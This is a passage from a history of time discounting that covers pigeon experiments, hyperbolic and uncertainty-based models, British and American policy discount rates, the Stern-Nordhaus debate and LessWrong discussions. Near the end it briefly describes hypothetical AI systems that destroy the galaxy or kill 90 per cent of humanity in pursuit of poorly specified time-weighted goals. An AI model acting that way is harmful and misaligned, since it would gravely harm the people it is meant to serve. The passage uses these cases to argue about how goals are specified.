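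These intuitions support only low rates. A rate of about 0.3 per cent a year is enough to favour saving the 5,000 people in Lloyd's example. The median answer in Frederick's survey corresponds to about 1.2 per cent a year, and some of that may reflect doubt about whether the rescue would succeed. Lloyd also agrees with Parfit and Mogensen that the discount must level off above zero, so even he does not defend a constant rate.

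## 1967 to 2009: hyperbolic discounting is observed, then derived from uncertainty

While philosophers argued about whether anyone should discount the future, psychologists began to measure how much animals do. They found that the discount rate fell as the delay grew, first in pigeons and then in people. Economists mostly attributed this to weak self-control, but some researchers later showed that reasonable uncertainty about the future can also produce a falling rate.

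### Pigeons that tie their own wings

In 1967 Shin-Ho Chung and Richard Herrnstein let hungry pigeons peck at two keys that both produced grain, one after a longer delay than the other. The birds seemed to peck each key in inverse proportion to its delay, so a key with a 4-second delay would get twice as many pecks as one with an 8-second delay. The fit was imperfect because the birds favoured the shorter delay more strongly when both delays were long.

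If a reward's value is its size divided by its delay, an animal will reverse some of its preferences as the delays change. Suppose a pigeon can have 2 seconds of access to grain after D seconds, or 4 seconds of access after D + 4 seconds. When D is 1, the small reward is worth 2/1 = 2 and the large one 4/5 = 0.8, so the bird should choose the small one. When D is 10, they are worth 0.2 and 0.29, so it should choose the large one. An exponential discounter would rank the two rewards the same way at every D.

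Rachlin and Green (1972), in *Commitment, Choice and Self-Control*, used the same reward sizes. Pigeons offered 2 seconds of grain immediately or 4 seconds of grain after a 4-second wait always took the small reward. Rachlin and Green then added a choice T seconds earlier, in which the bird could either keep both options for later or restrict itself to the large, delayed reward. When T was short, the birds kept both options and then took the small reward, but when T was long, they committed to the large one.

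In *Impulse control in pigeons* (1974), the psychiatrist George Ainslie reported a similar result with a key that only removed a temptation. A pigeon got a little food immediately if it pecked a key and more food later if it held back. Most birds pecked on more than 95 per cent of trials. Ainslie then added a key of another colour earlier in the trial, and pecking it prevented the tempting option from appearing. Three of the ten birds consistently pecked this key. They didn't peck it when it had no such effect, so they weren't simply pecking at whatever they saw.

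Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981), in *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*, looked for the reversal directly. They gave six pigeons a choice between 2 seconds of grain after D seconds and 4 seconds of grain after D + 4 seconds, and varied D between 0.01 and 12 over 320 sessions and eleven months. All six birds preferred the small reward when it was almost immediate, and switched to the large one at some D between 0.01 and 8 seconds. When the experimenters returned D to 0.01 seconds, four birds went back to the small reward and two kept choosing the large one. A fixed discount function can't explain those two, which had perhaps learned to wait.

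These experiments avoid the main problem with offering people money, because the birds ate the food when it arrived and could not borrow against it. In the 1981 experiment, choosing the quick reward also did not bring the next meal any sooner, since each trial lasted 60 seconds whichever key the bird pecked. Over 40 trials, a bird that always took the quick reward got 80 seconds of access to grain, and a bird that always waited got 160. The commitment keys also provide direct evidence that the birds' earlier and later preferences conflicted, because the same birds gave up an option in advance that they took when it was close. Still, very hungry birds waiting a few seconds for grain are in a very different situation from a person saving for retirement.

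### Mazur's formula

A reversal shows that the discount rate falls with delay, but not what shape the curve has. In 1987 the psychologist James Mazur published a way to measure the shape. A pigeon chooses repeatedly between a small reward after a fixed delay and a large reward after an adjustable one. The apparatus lengthens the adjustable delay if the bird keeps choosing the large reward, and shortens it if the bird keeps choosing the small one, until the bird picks each about equally often. The experimenter then changes the fixed delay and finds the new point of indifference.

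Suppose the large reward is worth three times as much as the small one. An exponential discounter who is indifferent will stay indifferent if both delays grow by a second, so each extra second of fixed delay requires exactly one extra second of adjustable delay. On a graph of one delay against the other, the line has a slope of 1, whatever the rewards are worth. For a hyperbolic discounter who faces a fixed delay d and an adjustable delay x, indifference requires

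1/(1 + kd) = 3/(1 + kx)

which gives x = 3d + 2/k. The slope is now 3, the ratio of the rewards. If k is 1 per second, a fixed delay of 0 matches an adjustable delay of 2 seconds, 5 matches 17, and 10 matches 32. If value were simply size divided by delay, the slope would also be 3, but a fixed delay of 0 would match an adjustable delay of 0.

Mazur's lines had slopes greater than 1 and started above zero, so they fitted neither the exponential curve nor the simple reciprocal. They fitted a value of A/(1 + kD), where A is the size of the reward and D is the delay. Mazur and Biondi later tested both species in *Delay-amount tradeoffs in choices by pigeons and rats*, with one portion of food against two, one against three, and two against three. The slopes again followed the ratio of the rewards.

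Exponential discounting could still explain these results. *Microfoundations of Discounting* (Adamou, Berman and colleagues, 2020) cites a 1996 observation by the psychologists Leonard Green and Joel Myerson that exponential discounters can reverse their preferences if they discount large rewards at a lower rate than small ones. A pigeon that discounted the large reward at a third of the rate for the small one would also produce a slope of 3. But its discount rate would have to be exactly inversely proportional to the size of the reward for every pair the experimenters tried, whereas the hyperbola needs only one value of k.

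### Fifteen dollars now

In 1981 the economist Richard Thaler asked people to imagine they had won $15 and to say how much they would need to receive later to make waiting equally attractive. Collins reports in *Exponential discounting anomalies* that the median answers were $30 for a wait of three months, $60 for a year and $100 for three years. With continuous compounding, these imply yearly discount rates of 277, 139 and 63 per cent. The last two columns of the table give the answers we would expect from an exponential and a hyperbolic discounter who both ask for $60 after a year, if we again treat a dollar as a unit of utility.

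| Delay | Median answer | Yearly rate | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $30 | 277% | $21 | $26 |
| 1 year | $60 | 139% | $60 | $60 |
| 3 years | $100 | 63% | $960 | $150 |

The hyperbola comes much closer, but it doesn't fit either. To match all three answers, k would have to fall from 4 per year at three months to about 1.9 at three years. The yearly rates also depended on the size of the prize. For a $3,000 prize, they fell from 62 per cent at three months to 23 per cent at three years.

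These answers are hard to interpret as discount rates for utility. Anyone who could borrow on a credit card should accept less than $30 in three months for giving up $15 today. The winnings were also hypothetical, and people with no settled view about such a trade may pick a round number that sounds fair.

In Thaler's more intuitive example, some people might take one apple today over two tomorrow, but nobody would choose one apple in a year over two in a year and a day. Experimenters found the same pattern with money. Ainslie recalls in his *Annotated Bibliography* that he and Varda Haendel found it in people with and without a substance abuse disorder, whether or not the money was real. Collins describes a 1995 study by Kris Kirby and Herrnstein in which 34 of 36 people switched from a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one as both delays got shorter. Most such studies tested stationarity,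 not time consistency.

One review suggests that most of the fall in the discount rate happens early. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue plotted discount factors from published studies against the length of the delays. The factors rose with the delay, but Collins points out that the trend disappears without the studies of delays of a year or less. A hyperbola would keep flattening after the first year, while a quasi-hyperbolic function is exponential after its initial drop.

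### Laibson's households

In "Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting" (1997), the economist David Laibson used the quasi-hyperbolic function to explain how people save. The households in his model hold cash, which they can spend immediately, and an asset that takes one period to sell, roughly like a house or a pension.

Suppose a household has £120 to spend over three years and earns no interest. Its utility each year is the logarithm of what it spends. With β = ½ and δ = 1, its weights on the three years are 1, ½ and ½, and it plans to spend £60, £30 and £30. In the second year, that year's weight rises to 1 while the third year's stays at ½, so the household would rather divide its remaining £60 into £40 and £20. If it foresees this, it can put £30 into the slow asset at the start. It then has only £30 in cash in the second year, so it carries out its original plan.

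Such a household spends its income when it arrives. If it gets an extra £5 in cash in the second year, it spends all £5, because it already wants to spend more than £30. If the slow asset gains £5 instead, spending that year doesn't change. An exponential household with β = 1 and the same holdings would save half of the extra cash. Any household that is short of cash and can't borrow may spend a windfall, but Laibson's household made itself short of cash on purpose.

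Laibson also suggested that easier credit might explain why Americans were saving less. If the household can borrow against its house immediately, the house no longer protects the third year's money, and the household spends £40 and £20 after all. On this view, a new kind of loan can make people worse off, judged by their own earlier plans, even though it only adds an option. The suggestion fits the fall in American saving, but rising share and house prices could also have led people to save less. Like the forms of binding that Strotz described, the slow asset does not increase saving in the first year.

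### Averaging over unknown hazards

Laibson treated the extra weight on the present as a fact about people's preferences. In 1998, Peter Sozou offered a different explanation, based on the possibility that a promised reward will never arrive. If something destroys the reward at a constant rate λ, called the hazard rate, the reward survives a delay t with probability e^(−λt), so someone who cares only about the expected reward will discount exponentially at the rate λ.

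Usually, though, she will not know λ. Sozou assumed that her beliefs about it follow an exponential distribution with mean k, so that low hazards are the most likely and very high ones are possible but rare. The probability density of λ is then (1/k)e^(−λ/k). To find the chance that the reward survives, we average e^(−λt) over all the possible hazards:

D(t) = ∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ, for λ from 0 to infinity

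The two exponentials combine into e^(−cλ), where c = 1/k + t. The integral of e^(−cλ) is 1/c, so

D(t) = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

which is Mazur's hyperbola. The psychological constant k has become the average hazard.

In *Hyperbolic discounting*, Said explains why the curve flattens. If a deal has lasted 80 months, its hazard is probably low, so it is likely to last until month 100. With an average hazard of 10 per cent a month, a new deal has a one in three chance of surviving its first 20 months, while a deal that has already lasted 80 months has an 82 per cent chance of surviving another 20.

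Said concludes that hyperbolic discounting might be rational, which is right for choices made on one occasion. Someone might prefer $50 now to $100 in six months, but $100 in nine months to $50 in three, only because a promise that survives three months is probably a good one. However, the same reasoning implies that she will still prefer to wait for the $100 once those three months have passed.

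In the earlier choice between $100 in ten weeks and $110 in eleven, with k = 0.2 per week, the agent on Sozou's account waits for the $110 because D(11)/D(10) is 0.938. If both payments are still on offer after ten weeks, she lowers her estimate of the hazard rate, because a high rate would probably have destroyed the deal by then. By Bayes's rule, the new density of λ is proportional to e^(−λ/k) × e^(−10λ), which is another exponential distribution, with a mean of k/(1 + 10k), or 0.067. Her discount factor for the next week is therefore 1/1.067 = 0.938, the same as she gave that week at the start, so she still waits for the $110.

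This holds for any k and any dates. If the reward has survived for a time s, its chance of lasting a further time t is D(s + t)/D(s), so the agent who updates gives later dates the same relative weights as she did at the start. The person whose hyperbolic weights depend on the calendar does the same. Ahmed's agent, who discounts by psychological connectedness, also averages over different rates of decay, but she forms new fragile memories each day, so her preferences do reverse.

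So Sozou's theory can explain Thaler's survey but not the pigeons that changed their minds. Adamou and colleagues object that the risk of not being paid can't explain discounting when that risk is negligible. This objection applies to Ainslie and Herrnstein's birds, which had thousands of trials in which to learn that the food always came. Perhaps the birds had inherited a rule of thumb from ancestors whose food often disappeared, and applied it in a laboratory where it was wrong, though it was useful in general.

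Adamou and colleagues also object that the result depends on a particular distribution of hazards. The exact hyperbola does depend on it, but any spread of possible hazards makes the average discount rate fall with delay, just as any mixture of fading connections did in Ahmed's argument.

### When changing course is reasonable

Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin proposed in 2005 that preference reversals could be reasonable. In their model, as Adamou and colleagues summarise it, the hazard rate is constant and known, but a reward may come earlier than expected.

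A simplified version with steady rates shows how this works. Suppose a bird can claim one of two fig trees. The small tree should have 10 ripe figs on day 20, and the large tree 15 on day 25. Rivals strip a tree at a rate of 10 per cent a day, and the figs ripen early at a rate of 5 per cent a day. If the due date is very far away, one of these two things will almost certainly happen first, and a third of the time it will be the early ripening. So the bird's chance of eating never falls below a third. For figs due in t days, the chance is

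D(t) = ⅓ + ⅔ e^(−0.15t)

On day 0, the small tree is worth 10 × 0.37 = 3.7 figs and the large one 15 × 0.35 = 5.2. If the choice is final, the bird should claim the large tree. If the small tree has ripened on schedule by day 20 and nothing has happened to the large one, the small tree is worth 10 figs and the large one 15 × 0.65 = 9.7, so the bird should switch to the small tree.

The bird knew the rates from the start, so unlike Sozou's agent, it learns nothing about the hazard as it waits. But the large tree has now had twenty days in which to ripen early and has not done so. When the due date was far off, much of the tree's value came from the chance that it would ripen early, and the exact due date hardly mattered. Five days before the due date, there is little time left for that to happen, and waiting mostly means five more days of risk from rivals.

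Whether this counts as a preference reversal depends on how strictly we define the term. Time has passed with no visible event, but the absence of an early harvest is new information. On day 0, the bird would have approved of the switch if it had thought ahead to this situation. So it would never benefit from binding itself to the large tree, because that would only remove an option it might want.

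Rachlin and Green's pigeons did bind themselves, as did three of Ainslie's. To explain this, we have to add an evolutionary step. Dasgupta and Maskin supposed that natural selection had shaped preferences to suit the average situation, in which rewards sometimes come early. An animal with such preferences would still reverse its choices in a laboratory where food always comes on time, and would lose food as a result. The theory would then explain where the preferences come from without showing that the pigeon, or a person in a similar experiment, chooses well.

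### Maximising the growth of wealth

Other researchers left risk out and changed the agent's goal. Adamou and colleagues assume that she wants her wealth to grow as fast as possible. The growth rate depends on whether she can reinvest what she earns, and whether taking the earlier payment frees her to look for the next one.

They compare a day labourer with a freelancer. The labourer picks one job each evening for the following day, so finishing early gains her nothing. The freelancer can start a new project as soon as she finishes the previous one. Combining these two situations with the two possibilities for reinvestment gives four kinds of discounting. In the table, r is the rate of return, H is the wait until the earlier payment, and D is the further wait until the later one.

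| | No reinvestment | Reinvestment at rate r |
|---|---|---|
| Next choice comes at a fixed time | No discounting | Exponential: e^(−rD) |
| Earlier payment frees her sooner | Hyperbolic: 1/(1 + D/H) | Roughly e^(−rD)/(1 + D/H), if payments are small compared with wealth |

Without reinvestment, the freelancer compares pay per week. If she can earn $100 in five weeks or $110 in six, the shorter project pays $20 a week and the longer one $18.33, so she prefers the shorter one. If the projects take 20 and 21 weeks instead, they pay $5 and $5.24 a week, and she prefers the longer one. At 10 and 11 weeks, both pay $10 a week and she is indifferent. Her choice between the payments changes as they get closer, but she always prefers the higher weekly pay. Here 1/H takes the place of Mazur's k, and it depends on the dates of the payments, not on her psychology.

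With reinvestment, her choice also depends on her wealth. Suppose she can have $1,000 in a year or $2,500 in two, and earns 3 per cent interest. If she starts with $500, her wealth grows faster with the earlier payment, at about 110 per cent a year compared with 90 for the later one. If she starts with $5,500, it grows faster with the later payment, at about 21 per cent compared with 19. So the model predicts that richer people will seem more patient, which Adamou and colleagues note that surveys have found. In Fisher's model, people who were short of cash and could not borrow also seemed impatient, but because they needed the money to live on.

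do Nascimento (2019), in *Rational hyperbolic discounting*, derives reversals from a similar idea. He assumes that someone who has to wait twice as long for a payment will receive such payments half as often. If M is a fifth of her wealth, taking M after one day makes her wealth grow by 20 per cent a day, while taking 2M after two days gives about 18 per cent. After two and three days, the growth rates are about 10 and 12 per cent, so she waits for the larger payment.

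Both models treat a single payment as if the agent could repeat the choice indefinitely. That suits a freelancer, but taking $100 from an experimenter doesn't free anyone to earn another $100. Ainslie and Herrnstein's pigeons were in the labourer's position, because every trial lasted a minute, and should not have discounted at all. Adamou and colleagues concede that their model becomes unrealistic at very short delays. For example, the freelancer would choose $1 in a minute over $1,000 in a day, because a dollar a minute is the faster rate of pay. Adamou and colleagues agree with the biologist Alex Kacelnik that animals may make one-off choices using a rule that evolved for repeated ones.

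### Uncertain interest rates

Averaging over unknown rates has influenced public policy more than psychology. In 1998 the economist Martin Weitzman applied it to the return on investment. Suppose the yearly return will be either 1 per cent or 7 per cent for ever, with equal probability. To find what $1,000 at some future date is worth today, Weitzman's method calculates its present value at each rate and averages the two values, rather than averaging the rates.

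| Years until the $1,000 | Value at 1% | Value at 7% | Average | Effective rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $990 | $932 | $961 | 4.0% |
| 10 | $905 | $497 | $701 | 3.6% |
| 100 | $368 | $0.91 | $184 | 1.7% |
| 500 | $6.74 | $0.00 | $3.37 | 1.1% |

At a constant 4 per cent, the $1,000 due in 100 years would be worth only $18, a tenth of the average in the table. At 7 per cent it would be worth almost nothing, so the average depends almost entirely on the 1 per cent case. As the period lengthens, the effective rate approaches the lowest rate that might turn out to be correct.

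In 2001 Weitzman reported asking 2,160 economists what rate to use for climate policy. Their answers averaged about 4 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 3. He fitted a gamma distribution to the answers, which includes Sozou's exponential distribution as a special case. The resulting rate starts at 4 per cent and falls to about 1.2 per cent after 100 years. But some of these economists probably disagreed about ethics as well as about future returns, and we can't settle the ethical disagreement by observing the economy later.

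Christian Gollier pointed out in 2004 that a similar calculation gives nearly the opposite answer. We can ask how much to invest now to have $1,000 on average in 100 years, instead of discounting $1,000 back to the present. A dollar grows to $2.72 at 1 per cent and to $1,097 at 7 per cent, for an average of $550, so investing $1.82 now is enough, compared with Weitzman's $184. The effective rate is 6.3 per cent and gets closer to 7 per cent as the period grows.

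But the $1.82 grows least when people most need the money. It grows to about $2,000 if returns are 7 per cent, in a world that is probably very rich, but to only $4.95 if they are 1 per cent, in a world that is probably much poorer. Gollier and Weitzman jointly showed in 2010 that if people plan their consumption well, the two methods agree once we count what the money adds to people's utility. The long-run rate then falls towards the lowest possible one, as Weitzman had said.

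We know today's real interest rate, but it changes over time. *Hyperbolic Discounting is Rational* (Farmer and Geanakoplos, 2009) models the rate as a geometric random walk, in which it goes up or down each period by a random proportion of its current level. Suppose the rate is 4 per cent for the first 50 years. For the next 50 it either doubles to 8 per cent or halves to 2, with equal chances, and after that it doubles or halves again. The average discount factors then imply a rate of 4 per cent over the first 50 years, 3.3 per cent over the next 50 and 2.1 per cent over the 50 after that. A benefit 150 years away is worth nearly four times as much as it would be at a constant 4 per cent.

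Over very long periods, the average discount function in this model falls as a power of the delay instead of exponentially, which is hyperbolic in the economists' looser sense. Whether real interest rates behave this way is an empirical question. Said reports that Richard Newell and William Pizer found in 2003 that a geometric random walk fitted two centuries of American bond rates better than the alternatives they tried. But two centuries of data is a short record for choosing a model of the next five centuries. If rates tend to return to a normal level after a rise or a fall, the effective rate will level off much sooner.

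Farmer and Geanakoplos argue that under this kind of uncertainty exponential discounting can be irrational. Their agent still has no reason to reverse her preferences merely because time passes. In 50 years she will learn whether the rate is 8 per cent or 2, and she may then drop a project that looked good before she knew, but she could have included that decision in her original plan.

### Britain's schedule and America's

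In 2003 the British Treasury adopted a declining schedule of discount rates in the *Green Book*, its manual for assessing public projects, citing uncertainty about the future. The rate is 3.5 per cent for the first 30 years, 3 per cent up to year 75 and 2.5 per cent up to year 125, then falls in steps to 1 per cent after year 300. The Treasury derived the initial 3.5 per cent from the Ramsey rule, using growth of 2 per cent, an η of 1, an allowance of 1 per cent for catastrophes and a pure time preference of 0.5 per cent.

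In the same year, the US Office of Management and Budget's Circular A-4 told federal agencies to assess regulations at two constant rates, 3 and 7 per cent. The 7 per cent was an estimate of what private capital earns before tax, and the 3 per cent came from the return on government bonds. For rules that affect later generations, agencies could add a calculation at a lower rate. In November 2023, the Biden administration replaced these rates with 2 per cent, and lower rates for the distant future. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the Office to revoke that revision and reinstate the 2003 circular.

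The table shows how much it would be worth paying now, in pounds or dollars, to prevent damage of 1 million.

| Years until the damage | British schedule | US at 3% | US at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 356,000 | 412,000 | 131,000 |
| 100 | 50,800 | 52,000 | 1,150 |
| 300 | 1,400 | 141 | less than 1 |

The British schedule and the lower American rate discount a benefit a century away by almost the same amount, because the British rate starts higher before it declines. The decline makes a large difference only beyond a century. For most regulations, the choice between 3 and 7 per cent matters far more than whether the rate declines.

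The British schedule counts years from the date of the assessment, so reassessing a project later can reverse the decision. Take a sea wall that would cost £1 million in 30 years and prevent £2.6 million of damage 30 years after that. If officials assess it today, they discount the second 30 years at 3 per cent a year, so the wall needs to prevent at least £2.43 million of damage, and it passes. If they reassess it in 30 years with the same schedule, they discount those years at 3.5 per cent. The wall then needs to prevent at least £2.81 million of damage, and it fails.

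Weitzman's argument does not support this change of mind. The officials have a reason to raise the rate if they have since learned that growth will be faster than expected, but if they simply restart the schedule from year one, they reject the wall only because time has passed. An American agency that used 3 per cent on both occasions would approve the wall each time.

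## 2006 to 2020: whether discount rates only reflect market returns

The British Treasury based its 3.5 per cent discount rate on judgements about growth and impatience, while the American Office of Management and Budget based its rates of 3 and 7 per cent on what investors earn. From 2006 climate economists argued over which method was right, and a smaller debate on internet forums raised a similar question about a single agent. If she values a dollar next year at 7 per cent less than a dollar now, she may care less about next year, or she may only be accounting for the return she could earn by investing the money.

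### Stern and Nordhaus

Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government recommended large and early cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. The American economist William Nordhaus, who favoured a slower start, replied that Stern's conclusion depended on his discount rate. Both men calculated the discount rate, r, with the Ramsey rule, r = δ + ηg, where δ is pure time preference, η is how fast marginal utility falls as consumption rises, and g is consumption growth. The last column of the table shows what it would be worth paying now to prevent $1 million of damage in 100 years.

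| | δ | η | g | Discount rate | Worth paying now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249,000 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4,700 |

Pure time preference accounts for only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between the Stern Review's discount rate and Nordhaus's. The rest comes from their different assumptions about how fast people will get richer and how much less a richer person gains from an extra dollar.

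Stern chose δ on ethical grounds. He thought economists could not infer it from markets, because the people climate change will hurt most are not yet born and cannot lend or borrow. Nordhaus did not want economists to substitute their own ethics for people's actual choices, so he picked values of δ and η that together reproduced the observed return on capital. Many other pairs would have reproduced it equally well. With growth at 2 per cent, Stern's δ of 0.1 per cent gives a return of 5.5 per cent if η is 2.7. When Nordhaus ran his model with Stern's δ and an η of about 3, the best policy was close to his original one. So someone can refuse to discount well-being, as Stern did, and still discount goods as heavily as Nordhaus.

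Nordhaus tried to show what Stern's values imply by imagining a wrinkle in the climate system that would reduce the world's consumption by 0.1 per cent every year from 2200, for ever. He calculated that under Stern's method the present generation should give up 56 per cent of a year's consumption to remove it. With η at 1, utility is logarithmic, so a 0.1 per cent fall in consumption reduces utility by 0.001 units in any year, however rich people are. At a δ of 0.1 per cent, these losses add up to about 0.82 units today, the same amount of utility the present generation loses by giving up 56 per cent of one year's consumption.

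This looks absurd, especially since the people of 2200 would be about twelve times as rich as we are. But the result depends on η as well as δ. If we raise δ to 1.5 per cent and leave η at 1, the sacrifice falls to 0.3 per cent of a year's consumption. If we leave δ at 0.1 per cent and raise η to 2, it falls to 0.4 per cent.

Partha Dasgupta did not object to Stern's δ but made a related criticism of his η. By Ramsey's formula for saving, a nation with a return of 4 per cent and Stern's values should save 97.5 per cent of its income. Raising η to 3 lowers this to 32.5 per cent. The formula assumes that saving is the only source of growth, and Stern's values would require much less saving if technology also improved. Still, anyone who rejects pure time preference needs another way to protect poorer, earlier generations from having to save too much, and a higher η is the obvious one.

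Nordhaus had another reason to care about market returns. A government with $1 million to spend for the benefit of people in 100 years could put it into a climate project that returns 1.4 per cent a year, or into ordinary capital at 5.5 per cent. The first would leave them $4 million and the second $211 million. A government that cared equally about every generation would choose the second, for the same reason that Fisher's winemaker should make wine however impatient she is. On this argument, we can use the market return to choose investments without treating it as a measure of how much anyone's well-being matters.

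The argument works only if somebody invests the money and keeps it invested for a century. If the government rejects the climate project and people spend the $1 million on holidays, their descendants get neither the project's benefits nor the investment's returns. The right return to use is also unclear. The 5.5 per cent that capital earns is partly a reward for risk, and buyers of American inflation-protected bonds accepted yields below zero in 2012 and again in 2020. An economist who based the discount rate on those yields would have given the future more weight than Stern did.

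In 2018 Moritz Drupp and colleagues published *Discounting Disentangled*, a survey of more than 200 discounting experts on what risk-free rate governments should use for projects whose effects last more than 100 years. The median answer was 2 per cent. More than three quarters were comfortable with that figure, and over 90 per cent would accept some rate between 1 and 3 per cent. That range includes Stern's 1.4 per cent but not Nordhaus's 5.5, though the comparison is a little unfair to Nordhaus because his rate was for risky capital.

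The most common answer for δ was zero, while the median was 0.5 per cent and the mean 1.1 per cent. Most of the experts did not simply apply the Ramsey rule. Their mean answers for its parts (1.1 per cent for δ, 1.35 for η and 1.7 per cent for growth) give a rate of 3.4 per cent, but they recommended 2.3 per cent on average. On average, they thought ethical considerations should get somewhat more weight than facts about how people and markets behave.

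### Clean water in 2008 and 2009

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of artificial intelligence, made a more general case against discounting. He objected to a discount rate in an agent's *pure preferences*, meaning what it wants for its own sake. He thought it was plain discrimination to say that a poor family's clean water in 2008 is literally 5 per cent more important than a similar family's in 2009. He did not object to discounting money for inflation, for the returns on other investments, or for the chance that a catastrophe will destroy what the money buys.

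Yudkowsky argued largely from compounding. If each year of delay removes 5 per cent of a person's weight, then saving one person from torture today justifies the torture of 168 people a century from now, or of a googol people (a 1 followed by a hundred zeros) 4,490 years from now. He also applied the rate to the past, using the example of the philosopher Giordano Bruno, who was burned at the stake in Rome in 1600. He wrote that anyone who would not burn 1,226,786,652 people today to save Bruno does not really have a 5 per cent discount rate.

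A discounter can easily reply to the last example that her discount function gives weights only to events that come after her choice. She can't affect what happened in 1600, so she need not give it any weight. Only someone who ties weights to the calendar, and thinks events matter more the earlier they happen, has to say that Bruno counts for a billion of us. But Yudkowsky could have made the same point about future events. A Roman with a 5 per cent discount rate who could have rescued Bruno in 1600 would have done so even if it meant burning 1.2 billion people in 2008, which is no easier to accept.

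Yudkowsky's examples are a much stronger objection to a 5 per cent rate than to discounting itself. At 0.01 per cent a year, one person today counts for as much as 1.01 people in a century or 1.04 people in 408 years. Against a rate that low, his remaining argument is the comparison to discrimination, and whether that comparison is fair depends on the arguments about arbitrariness that Parfit and Sullivan had with their critics.

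One reader thought the argument ignored what people reveal in the market. An interest rate of 5 per cent means that people will generally trade $1.05 next year for $1 today. The reader asked why it would be absurd to treat a family's water the same way if people want this for themselves. But in Fisher's model, people with no time preference make the same trade. And even if people did discount their own later pleasures, that would not by itself justify discounting water that belongs to somebody else.

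Yudkowsky had met people who wanted to create a general artificial intelligence but could not make their mathematics work for an endless future, so they proposed that it plan only a thousand years ahead. He warned that such a machine would have no reason to avoid blowing up the galaxy in year 1,001. Another reader replied that it would have a reason if it served human wishes, since people in year 1,000 would not want to live in a galaxy that was about to explode. Under this reply, the people of year 1,001 are protected only because other people care about them.

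Carl Shulman had suggested to him that a machine with a 5 per cent discount rate would spend almost everything it had on trying to travel back in time, because goods in the distant past would have enormous weight. The argument again assumes that weights keep growing further into the past. A reader pointed out that a machine with no pure time preference might also want to travel back, to start investing sooner. A dollar invested at 5 per cent in 1600 would have become $442 million by 2008.

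### The go player who never plays

In a 2011 discussion on LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky had founded, one participant defended discounting future utility itself. The participant thought Yudkowsky should have asked how much someone deciding in 2007 should care about each of the two families, and that she could reasonably care more about 2008 because she would have another year to do something about 2009. But that is a reason to act on the more urgent problem first. A pure time preference would still apply if she knew she would never get another chance to help the second family, but this reason would not.

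The participant's better argument concerned a woman who expects to play the board game go in a coffee shop for ever. She gains one unit of utility for each win and loses one for each defeat. If she plays slowly, she finishes one game an hour and wins 70 per cent, for an average gain of 0.4 units an hour. If she plays fast, she finishes three and wins 60 per cent, for an average gain of 0.6. Her total utility is infinite either way, but she can compare the gains per hour and choose to play fast.

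Then a professional offers her lessons. Each lesson takes a week, lowers her utility by 50 units, and turns 1 per cent of her remaining losses into wins. If she normally plays 50 hours a week, the first lesson leaves her 80 units worse off, including the 30 she would have gained by playing. She then gains an extra 1.2 units every week. She is ahead after 67 weeks and stays ahead for ever, so the lesson is worth taking. The same is true of every later lesson, because there are always some losses left to remove. So she takes lessons for ever, giving up 50 units a week, and never plays again.

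If she discounts the future at 5 per cent a year, she avoids this problem. She takes 194 lessons over nearly four years and then goes back to the coffee shop.

Without discounting, no number of lessons is best. The neutral player could choose 1,000 lessons and do very well, but 1,001 would be slightly better. This is a problem for the view that a rational agent always has a best option, but it doesn't follow that she should be impatient. The participant partly conceded this by noting that a constant risk of death has the same effect on her calculations as discounting. If she has a 5 per cent chance of dying each year and no time preference, she stops after 189 lessons.

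The participant's main opponent held that such practical limits explain nearly all discounting. A chess program with little computing power looks only a few moves ahead, so it may take a pawn and fall into a trap that a stronger program would have seen. It behaves as if it valued pawns now over victory later. The participant objected that chess is a bad example, since a win in fifty moves counts for as much as a win in five. I think this supports the opponent's point, because it means a program can look impatient without preferring earlier wins. But ignoring what one can't foresee is different from caring less about it. A faster computer would make the weak program look less impatient, but it wouldn't remove an actual preference for earlier rewards.

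The two also argued about how to detect a pure time preference in somebody who might die. The opponent proposed making her life safer. If her discount rate then fell, it had been a response to risk, and if it did not change, it was part of what she ultimately wanted. But a discount rate can reflect both risk and a pure time preference. Someone with a pure time preference of 2 per cent a year and a 5 per cent yearly risk of death discounts at about 7 per cent in all. If the risk falls to 1 per cent, she will, if she is sensible, discount at about 3 per cent. The fall shows only that she takes the risk into account. Her time preference is what remains after subtracting the risk from the total.

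They agreed on more than their tone suggested. The opponent thought an agent could value whatever it liked, and could rationally have a pure time preference. He objected to building one into a machine as a stand-in for risk, ignorance and lost opportunities. The machine could work out how much those things matter and revise its estimate as they changed, but it would keep a discount rate in its utility function even after the reasons for it had gone.

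### Exponential discounting and the galaxy

In *Rationalists don’t care about the future* (2011), Phil Goetz argued on the same forum that a rational agent who discounts exponentially has almost no interest in what happens to the galaxy. He presented this as a problem to solve because he disliked the conclusion.

He imagined a civilisation that spreads from the centre of the Milky Way at the speed of light and gets utility each year in proportion to the number of stars it has reached. He treated the galaxy as a flat disc 100,000 light years across with 100 billion stars, most crowded at the centre. After t years, the civilisation has reached about 120t² stars, if we ignore the thinning towards the edge, which only strengthens his argument. Goetz took the discount rate from the return on investment. He assumed that money roughly doubles every ten years, so a unit of utility loses half its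 weight every ten years. The value today of what happens in year t is then proportional to

t² × 2^(−t/10)

Squaring makes the first factor grow quickly at first, but each doubling takes longer than the last, while the second factor halves every ten years. The product therefore rises for about 29 years and then falls toward zero.

Goetz swapped two numbers when he calculated that everything after the first ten years makes up only 3.3 per cent of the total. The full integral of t² × 2^(−t/10) is about 6,006. About 200 of that comes from the first ten years and 5,805 from later years, but he gave 5,805 as the figure for the first decade. Later years therefore make up 96.7 per cent of the total.

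The correction changes the timescale more than the conclusion. Half of the total value falls within the first 39 years and 99 per cent within about 121. By then the civilisation has reached fewer than two million of its 100 billion stars, and all the others add less than 1 per cent of the total. If everybody died in year 200, the loss would be about 0.01 per cent. If the civilisation spread in three dimensions instead of two, so that the number of stars grew with t³, the 99 per cent mark would move only from 121 years to 145.

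Goetz considered whether better technology could solve the problem by extracting more utility from each star, but he expected this to reach physical limits fairly soon. Exponential growth would help if it continued for ever and was at least as fast as the discounting. He was also uneasy about dropping the discount rate, because an agent that gave the far future full weight might do terrible things to present people for its sake. His example was a machine that kills 90 per cent of humanity because they threaten a precarious transition.

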